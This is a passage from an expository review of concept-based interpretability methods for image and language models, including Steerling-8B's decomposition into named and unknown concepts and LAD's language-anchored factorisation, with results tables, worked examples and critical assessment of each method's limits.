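Marcou and colleagues try to make the unnamed part respond when a user corrects a concept. For each image, their model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the logits of the concepts and a set of unnamed variables. The distribution has a mean for each logit and a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together. An S-shaped function turns each logit into a probability, with a logit of 0 corresponding to 50 percent. The model draws a yes or no for every concept and unnamed variable, and a linear layer predicts the class from all of them.

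When a user corrects the concepts, the model replaces their logits with corrected values z and moves the means of the unnamed variables to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_r and μ_c are the original means of the unnamed variables and the concepts, Σ_rc contains the covariances between the two groups, and Σ_cc contains those among the concepts. Each correction is a yes or no. The model converts "no" into the 5th percentile of its predicted probabilities for that concept on the training images, and "yes" into the 95th percentile.

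Suppose the model predicts "stripes" with a mean logit of 2, a probability of 88 percent, and an unnamed variable with a mean logit of 1, or 73 percent. The variance of "stripes" is 1, and its covariance with the unnamed variable is 0.5. If the user says there are no stripes and the corrected logit is −3, the mean of the unnamed variable becomes 1 + 0.5 × (−3 − 2) = −1.5, or 18 percent. If the covariance were zero, it would stay at 73 percent.

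The researchers also adapt Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty for errors a model makes when given the correct concepts. In their version, the model first updates its unnamed variables with the formula above.

They tested the model on the CUB birds and on Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. To test an incomplete vocabulary, they cut the bird attributes from 112 to 22 and the animal attributes from 85 to 9. The nine animal attributes they kept were black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly before any corrections.

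| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model with concepts only | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| With 20 unnamed variables | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| With 20 unnamed variables and the extra penalty | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true concept labels | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

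The unnamed variables hardly matter with the full lists, but they add 19 points for birds and 23 for animals with the short lists and the extra penalty. The animal model is also far more accurate than a linear classifier given the true values of all nine attributes, so it probably uses much information that those attributes don't contain.

The bird model's lead over the ordinary network is less impressive because Marcou and colleagues gave the ordinary network a hidden layer the same size as the bottleneck, which is only 42 numbers when there are 22 concepts. The matching size probably explains why the ordinary network's accuracy fell when the concept list shrank, even though that network never uses the concepts.

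Correcting all 22 bird attributes on the short list raised accuracy from 68.2 percent to above 90 percent. But every photograph of a species has the same labels, so a user who supplies them gives the model strong hints about the species. The result shows that corrections influence the predicted class, but not that each score describes what is visible in a particular photograph.

The most informative test used 500 unnamed variables instead of 20. Without the extra penalty, accuracy barely changed as the researchers corrected more concepts, but with it, accuracy rose about as much as it had with 20 variables. Both versions updated their unnamed variables by the same formula, so the formula alone was not enough to make corrections work. Marcou and colleagues point out that a concept and an unnamed variable can rise and fall together from image to image because their means do, while the covariance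 the model predicts within each image stays small. A correction then barely moves the unnamed variable, which may explain why accuracy hardly changed without the penalty.

It is therefore unclear how much the Gaussian contributes. A useful comparison would be a model trained with the same penalty whose unnamed variables stay fixed when a user corrects a concept. The tests also measure accuracy after corrections, not how much of a prediction comes from the named concepts. A model could respond strongly to corrections and still base most of its uncorrected predictions on the unnamed variables.

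### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

The company Guide Labs applied the idea to a language model, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and learned its named concepts during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. The model fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing one token at a time from left to right. All the measurements of it here are the developer's own.

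No existing vocabulary was large enough, so the developers made one automatically. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with free-form phrases, producing about 14 million different tags. The developers grouped these into about 33,600 topics and added lists for tone, references to demographic groups, and categories relevant to AI alignment, for a total of 33,732 entries. A smaller model then used the vocabulary to label the training text, about 11 billion passages.

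At each position in a text, Steerling-8B produces an activation vector h of 4,096 numbers just before its last layer. It splits this vector into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The named part k̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the named concepts. Each weight is between 0 and 1 and is the model's estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. The part û is a similar sum over 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have directions but no labels from the vocabulary. The residual ε is whatever remains. The last layer has a weight vector W_y for every token y that the model could write, and the token's score, or logit, is

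ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. In the final version, each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts.

As in Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), the residual ε makes the sum exact, so anyone editing a concept must hold ε fixed. Suppose a token scores 10, with 5 points from named concepts, 4 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. Deleting a named concept worth 3 points lowers the score to 7. If the model then recalculated ε as h − k̂ − û, the residual's contribution would grow by 3 points and the score would return to 10.

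### The losses that separate the parts

Unlike IBD, Steerling-8B learns its concept directions together with the rest of the network. Three equally weighted losses, added to the ordinary language-modelling loss, shape the split.

The concept loss ties the named weights to the labels. A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the model combines its estimates for the individual tokens into the probability that at least one expresses the concept. If the estimates for two tokens are 0.5 and 0.2, this probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. The loss penalises differences between the combined probability and the label.

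The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part, û, to match what is left of h after subtracting the directions of all concepts that the labels list as present. It penalises the squared difference between the two. If û matched this target and the named weights matched the labels, ε would be zero.

The independence loss penalises covariance between the named part, k̂, and the unnamed part, û, which discourages û from repeating what k̂ contains. Madsen and colleagues try to remove this covariance so that an edit to a named concept leaves no copy of the same evidence in the unnamed part, whereas Marcou and colleagues want some covariance so that a correction can pass from one part to the other. Zero covariance rules out only linear dependence, so the two parts could still share information in other ways.

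The training schedule also teaches the network not to depend on ε. It switches ε off at random, 10 percent of the time at first and 30 percent later. Early in training, the last layer receives the correct concept labels in place of the model's own estimates. The developers gradually reduced this substitution and ended it during a later stage called mid-training.

The named and unknown parts did not stay separate. The independence loss was close to zero for about two thirds of the main training run, then rose sharply to 1.907 by the end. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to a schedule that masked more and more of the text while giving the model less help from correct labels. Mid-training lowered the loss to 1.546, but training the model to follow instructions then raised it by about 85 percent, to 2.863. The version that answers users' questions therefore has more overlap between the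 two parts than either earlier version.

### How much of a score the concepts supply

To measure how much the model relies on its concepts, Madsen and colleagues calculate

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

and average it over predictions on text that the model did not see in training. The result was 85.1 percent after the main training run, 87.6 percent after mid-training and 89.3 percent after instruction training. The residual accounted for the other 14.9, 12.4 and 10.7 percent.

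These percentages count the unknown concepts as well as the named ones, so they set only an upper limit on the named share. A model could score 89.3 percent even if nearly all of that came from unknown concepts.

Using absolute values can also understate how much the residual matters. Suppose the named concepts add 5 points to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The formula gives the concepts a share of 9/10, even though the residual supplies half of the total score of 2.

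The developers also trained much smaller models, with computing budgets spanning about three orders of magnitude. The share rose with compute, both for models that fill in masked tokens and for ordinary left-to-right models. To extrapolate, the developers fitted two kinds of curve to the results from the small mask-filling models.

| Curve fitted to | Predicted share for Steerling-8B | Share at unlimited scale |
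|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 91.5% | 100% |
| Model size and amount of training text separately | 84.4% | 86.4% |

The measured share after mid-training, 87.6 percent, lies between the two predictions. The curve that treats model size and text separately fits the small models better, and under it the residual never disappears. The experiments support a rising share over the range tested, but they can't show whether the residual would eventually become unnecessary in larger models.

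Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual, ε, from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The share became 100 percent by construction, but the model predicted text worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy was about 31 percent without the residual and 36 percent with it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The residual evidently carried information the model needed, even with tens of thousands of unknown concepts available.

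The residual plays a larger role because the developers save memory by restricting the directions of all the unknown concepts to a space of 256 dimensions. In the smaller model, lifting this restriction raised the concepts' share from about 80 to 90 percent, but it didn't make the model more capable and made the unknown-concept part many times larger.

### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The table gives average scores on seven tests before instruction training and on six partly different tests after it.

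| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The paper describes Steerling-8B as scoring within about 10 percent of the other models' average. That is roughly right before instruction training, but afterwards the model scores about 26 percent below the average. The developers say the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the table doesn't show how much of either gap the concepts caused. An otherwise identical model trained on the same text without concepts would be a better comparison.

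The developers made that comparison with their smaller models and concluded that adding concepts reduces performance by a small amount that is the same at every scale. Their fits are not precise enough to establish this firmly. For the left-to-right models, the estimated loss at unlimited scale is 1.857 without concepts and 1.193 with them, which would mean that concepts eventually make a model better. A more likely explanation is that tiny models do unusually badly with concepts, because the concept machinery makes up about 89 percent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 percent of Steerling-8B. This makes the improvement with size look steeper than it would otherwise. The results give some reason to think that the reduction in performance stays manageable in larger models, but they don't determine how large it is.

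### Changing the network instead of explaining it

Steerling-8B's concept directions, unlike those that probes find, are part of the calculation that produces each score, so their contributions to that last step are not estimates.

But the method achieves this by building a different network, so its explanations apply to Steerling-8B and reveal little about how LLaMA3 or a ResNet-50 works. IBD still leaves a large residual for ResNet-50, because nobody changed that network to suit the vocabulary. This limitation matters to someone investigating a model already in use, but it may not matter to an organisation about to train a new one.

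The exact sum also covers only the step from h to the token scores. Thirty-two layers of ordinary processing produce h, and the weights of the named concepts are estimates computed from it. A user can learn that a concept such as "state elections" raised the score of a word, but not how the model detected that topic in the text. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not make the whole model understandable.

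### Exact contributions with uncertain labels

Leakage can make a label incomplete even when the concept's contribution is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender.

They check the labels by listing the tokens whose scores each concept direction raises most and asking a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well these tokens match the concept's name. The average rating for a random sample of concepts was 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after instruction training. Readers can't tell from these averages which labels are wrong, and the token lists don't cover everything that activates a concept.

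An experiment with the smaller model shows how little the rest of the system depends on good labels. The developers kept giving the last layer the correct concept labels half of the time in one version, and reduced that share to zero during training in another. The two versions were about equally capable, and the sum was exact in both, but the label rating reached about 3.7 in the first and stalled near 2.6 in the second.

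The developers also asked people to evaluate the vocabulary. Annotators saw words that are unusually common in passages with a given label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and that the words were incoherent in 17 percent. In other ratings, covering 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The automatic names therefore seem to describe the text reasonably well. However, people did not evaluate the directions that the model learned for the concepts, so these results don't show whether each direction stands for the same thing as its name.

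Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" lowers the scores of words about publishing, but it also makes unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the direction had been lowering their scores. The developers therefore subtract a concept's contribution only from the scores that it raises. This improves the text, but the edit no longer removes the concept's whole contribution to the scores.

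Editing concepts also worked less well than the exact sum might suggest. After the main training run, the developers added the direction of each of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the activations of the model's later layers, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2. These edits produced more of the concept than describing it in the prompt did (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the text was much less fluent (0.97 compared with 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the developers added their directions. The developers link this failure to rarer concepts.

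The researchers concluded that the model had never encountered such edits during training. In mid-training, they added short phases that inserted concept directions and penalised the model if it failed to respond. The rating for the desired concept then rose to 1.25 and fluency to 1.06, still well below the fluency that prompting achieved before mid-training. This result and the test with 500 unnamed variables suggest that controlling a model by editing its concepts requires training it to respond to edits, even if the named and unnamed parts already add up exactly.

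## Fitting concept directions to the network and naming them

Steerling-8B's concept directions fit the network because the developers trained it around them. For an existing network, an analyst can instead look for directions that reconstruct its activations well, and name them afterwards.

One way to find such directions is matrix factorisation. The analyst stacks activation vectors from many image positions into a table A, with one row per position, and looks for two smaller tables such that

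A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a direction, and the coefficients in U specify how much of each direction every position contains. A common version, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in W or U, so the directions can add up but never cancel. A sparse autoencoder, which TEXTER also uses, does a similar job with thousands of directions.

A close fit is easier to achieve when the directions don't have to come from a fixed vocabulary. For example, principal component analysis finds the ten directions that reconstruct a set of activations (measured from their average) with the smallest possible squared error, so no set of ten named directions can do better.

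### Subspaces and their complement

Vielhaben and colleagues introduced Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), which allows a concept to be a subspace spanned by many directions. MCD groups activation vectors that are combinations of one another, then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions within each group. It treats the orthogonal complement, the subspace at right angles to all the concepts, as one more concept.

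With the complement included, the contributions add up to the class score, apart from the bias. To measure how much of the class weight vector w the concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues define a completeness score

η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

where w⊥ is the part of w in the complement. This is the share of squared length that the concepts cover, which was 27 percent for "sofa" and "cushion" in the "living room" example. The complement plays the same role as the residual in Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD).

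The researchers tested MCD on ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50 trained by a newer procedure. On average, 4.8 concepts covered half of the squared length of the class weights, compared with 146.7 single directions from principal component analysis. MCD's explanation therefore has fewer parts to name, but it uses more directions, because each concept had about 44 dimensions, for a total of roughly 212.

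Broad concepts are also harder to name precisely. MCD measures a concept's strength by the length of the activation vector's component in the concept's subspace, so two vectors that point in very different directions within that subspace can count equally. For a photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues tentatively describe the first concept by two features, "windows/livery".

How much the concepts cover depends heavily on how the network was trained. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", η was 0.49 for the newer ResNet-50 and 0.89 for an older one with the same architecture. Averaged over the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less in the newer network than three did in the older one. A large residual may therefore be due to the network's training as well as a poor choice of concepts.

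Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately do not push their concepts towards human ones. They argue that pushing concepts this way when explaining an already trained network could make the network look more interpretable than it is.

### Exact contributions in FaCT

*FaCT* eliminates the residual by changing the network. It inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes only the reconstruction to the later layers. Information that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct therefore can't affect the prediction.

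To make the contributions add up exactly, FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and multiply each input by weights that depend on that input. In the simplest case, a unit with a weight vector v of length 1 turns an input x into

(v · x) × |cos(v, x)|

where cos(v, x) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, of which the first number contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2. A chain of such layers still acts as a single set of weights for any one image, so each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions.

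Removing a concept can change the score by a different amount than the concept's exact contribution. If the second number in the example is set to zero, v · x is 1.8 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.08. The output falls by 3.92, more than the 3.2 the second number contributed, because removing it also changes the weight on the first number.

FaCT's contributions were nevertheless better than two approximate measures at identifying the concepts whose deletion harms predictions most. In the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a handful of concepts were active in every image. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation. When they protected them from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, and FaCT's ranking still did better than the alternatives.

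Adding the autoencoder to the B-cos network lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points. However, as with Steerling-8B, the explanations apply only to the modified network.

The meaning of each concept is less certain than its contribution. Volunteers in a 38-person study found FaCT's concepts easier to interpret than the network's individual channels, but gave some concepts low scores. According to the paper's appendix, faithful contributions do not guarantee interpretable concepts.

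The researchers named the concepts with CLIP-Dissect, a tool that looks for the English word whose CLIP scores across many images best match a feature's activity. They kept the best of its top three suggestions for each of six concepts that led the network to classify a basketball photograph as volleyball. The concept they describe as "limbs" got the name "flexible", and the one they describe as "person with shirt" got "rugby". Two others got "volleyball" and "basketball", which only repeat the class names. The contributions of all six concepts were exact despite these names.

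### How well names predict activity

If a name fits a learned direction, someone who knows the name should be able to predict when the direction is active. Gu, Beattie and colleagues tested this in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), using features that sparse autoencoders had learned from two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. For each of 1,000 sampled features, they chose five pairs of photographs. The encoder represented the two photographs in each pair similarly overall, but the feature was much more active in one than in the other.

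GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, then picked the photograph that activated the feature more strongly. In one version of the test, it was given only a text description, which the same model had written from the images that activated the feature most. In other versions, it was given example images. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for DINOv3; guessing would score 50.

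| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Images with high activity | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Images with high and low activity | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Someone who knew the answer in 18 percent of cases and guessed in the rest would score 59 percent. The descriptions worked better on ImageNet, whose classes are more varied, but were still wrong about a quarter of the time. Results for SigLIP 2 were similar or slightly lower.

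These numbers depend on the task and the model as well as the descriptions. The similar pairs make the task deliberately hard, and the model may misjudge a photograph even when the description is right. But the model did better with images than with text in every comparison, so the descriptions left out some useful information.

Different properties often occur in the same place. If a feature responds to a speckled wing, the images that activate it most don't show on their own whether it represents the speckles, their density or their colour. Gu and colleagues therefore raised and lowered a feature's activity and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into images. Adding these edited images to the high-activity examples improved the model's choices in seven of eight comparisons, usually by one to three points.

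Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain a feature from captions of small image patches, then predict the feature's activity on other patches from that explanation. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Across several kinds of autoencoder, standard measures such as reconstruction error and sparsity did not correlate with this score or with one another.

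### Fixing the names before fitting the directions

Names attached afterwards can describe only what the factorisation happened to find. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use names to guide the factorisation from the start. IBD and SpLiCE fix the concept directions and fit the coefficients. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), fixes the coefficients and fits the directions:

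1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes 25 short phrases for one class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. Filters remove near-duplicates and phrases that repeat the class name.
2. For each image of the class, LAD draws a small red circle at one position of a grid after another. CLIP scores how well each marked image matches each phrase, and these scores form a table S.
3. LAD finds the non-negative directions W that minimise ‖A − S Wᵀ‖², where A holds the network's activations at the same positions.
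4. For a new image, LAD keeps W and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the image's activations.

Suppose a cat photograph has two positions and the network produces two numbers at each.

| Position | CLIP score for "pointy ears" | CLIP score for "soft fur" | Network's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.3 | 0.1 | (6, 2) |
| Body | 0.1 | 0.3 | (2, 6) |

The directions (20, 0) for "pointy ears" and (0, 20) for "soft fur" reproduce both rows exactly. At the head, for example, 0.3 × (20, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 20) = (6, 2). If a position in a new image has activations (8, 2), LAD assigns it 0.4 of "pointy ears" and 0.1 of "soft fur".

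Step 4 does not use CLIP, so these new coefficients depend only on the network's activations. If the first number also responds to pointed roofs, LAD will report "pointy ears" for a pointed roof. The method does not check whether the direction's label still applies.

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with ICE, CRAFT and FACE, three methods that learn unnamed factors. FACE also trains its factors to preserve the network's predictions. The main tests covered 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34 and 364 Places365 scenes with a ResNet-50, using 25 concepts per class. A third test used photographs of the retina.

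The insertion score measures how well a prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added back, and the deletion score measures how much it worsens as they are removed. Higher is better for both.

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion | Retina deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.863 |
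| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 | 0.455 |

Naming concepts does not always make an explanation less faithful, as LAD is not consistently worse than the unnamed methods. FACE leads by about 0.04 on deletion for ordinary photographs, while LAD leads on insertion and on the retina. Results on four more ImageNet networks were also mixed. FACE did clearly better on deletion for ResNeXt-50 (0.961 compared with 0.867), and LAD did clearly better for MobileNetV3, a small network (0.946 compared with 0.781).

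However, LAD is less restricted than IBD. IBD uses the same direction for "sofa" in every class, learned independently of the classes it explains. LAD fits new directions for each class, so "wings" could have one direction for eagles and an unrelated one for airliners. The language model is also given the class when it generates the phrases, and the filters miss some circular ones, such as "ambulance text" for "ambulance".

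### What the LAD scores establish

The network predicted the same class from LAD's reconstruction as from the original activations essentially every time, but the same was true of most of the unnamed reconstructions. This agreement is easy to achieve when a method is fitted to one class at a time. The average activation vector of many electric guitar photographs would probably be classified as an electric guitar, so a method that replaced every guitar photograph's activations with this average could match the network's prediction on every photograph that the network classifies correctly. Akash and colleagues left out one Places365 scene because the network never recognised it, which suggests that they tested mainly on correct predictions.

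The deletion scores are more informative. In an ablation on ImageNet, the researchers learned the factorisation's coefficients instead of taking them from CLIP. Agreement stayed at 1.000 and insertion fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The researchers conclude that language guides the fit towards directions that matter to the classifier.

LAD's advantage probably does not come from better reconstruction, because a factorisation that also learns its coefficients has more freedom to fit the activations. High scores are also possible without language. FACE, which learns its coefficients and uses no phrases, reached 0.939 by training its factors to preserve the predictions.

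The ablation also changes two things, since LAD's coefficients are both fixed and derived from language. A test could separate them by keeping the coefficients fixed but computing them from the wrong phrases, such as phrases about eagles for photographs of guitars. If deletion stayed near 0.9, the meaning of the phrases would not be the cause of that score.

According to Akash and colleagues, CLIP initially ranks the concepts of a class fairly uniformly. If the 25 maps for electric guitars are nearly alike, each fitted direction could realistically end up resembling the average guitar activation. Removing several of these directions would then damage the prediction regardless of what the phrases meant.

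As with IBD's directions, even a very high deletion score can't confirm the individual names. Swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "soft fur" in the cat example wouldn't change any score. A test like the one by Gu and colleagues could detect the swap, because the evaluator would receive only the phrase "pointy ears" and have to predict which of two new cat photographs has the larger coefficient.

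The percentages that LAD attaches to its concepts measure each concept's share of the reconstructed activations, not of the class score. In the cat example, each of the two concepts has a 50 percent share. But if the class weight vector for "cat" is (1, 0), the whole score comes from the direction labelled "pointy ears".

### Retinas, skin and transformers

LAD's best results are on retinal photographs. The network, a DenseNet-121, classified each one as normal or as showing one of four diseases, with an average accuracy per class of 75.5 percent. The phrases described signs of disease, and a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images located those signs. LAD's deletion score, averaged over the four diseases, was 0.954, well above FACE's 0.863. Akash and colleagues suggest that LAD does well because the signs of these diseases occupy small, distinct regions.

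In one photograph of age-related macular degeneration, the map for the concept "drusen-like structures" highlights yellow deposits typical of the disease. This supports the name more directly than the deletion score does, because the concept appears where a specialist would expect it. Ophthalmologists could rate many such maps to measure how often this happens.

The names fit less well on photographs of skin lesions. LAD again achieved perfect agreement and an insertion score of 0.980, but its deletion score was only 0.418. CRAFT and FACE scored even lower on deletion, at 0.366 and 0.254, so the names alone can't explain LAD's low score. In the maps for a mole, "skin irregularity" and "irregular shape" were active in a ring around the edge but not in the pigmented centre, which matters more to a dermatologist. This suggests that the deletion score was low because removing these concepts left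 most of the network's evidence in place.

The researchers also tried LAD on a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and collects information from them in a separate class token. Agreement and insertion were both 0.98, but deletion was 0.02. Akash and colleagues warn against comparing this deletion figure with the others, because the class token had already gathered information from the patches before the deletion. The maps also located concepts poorly. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile.
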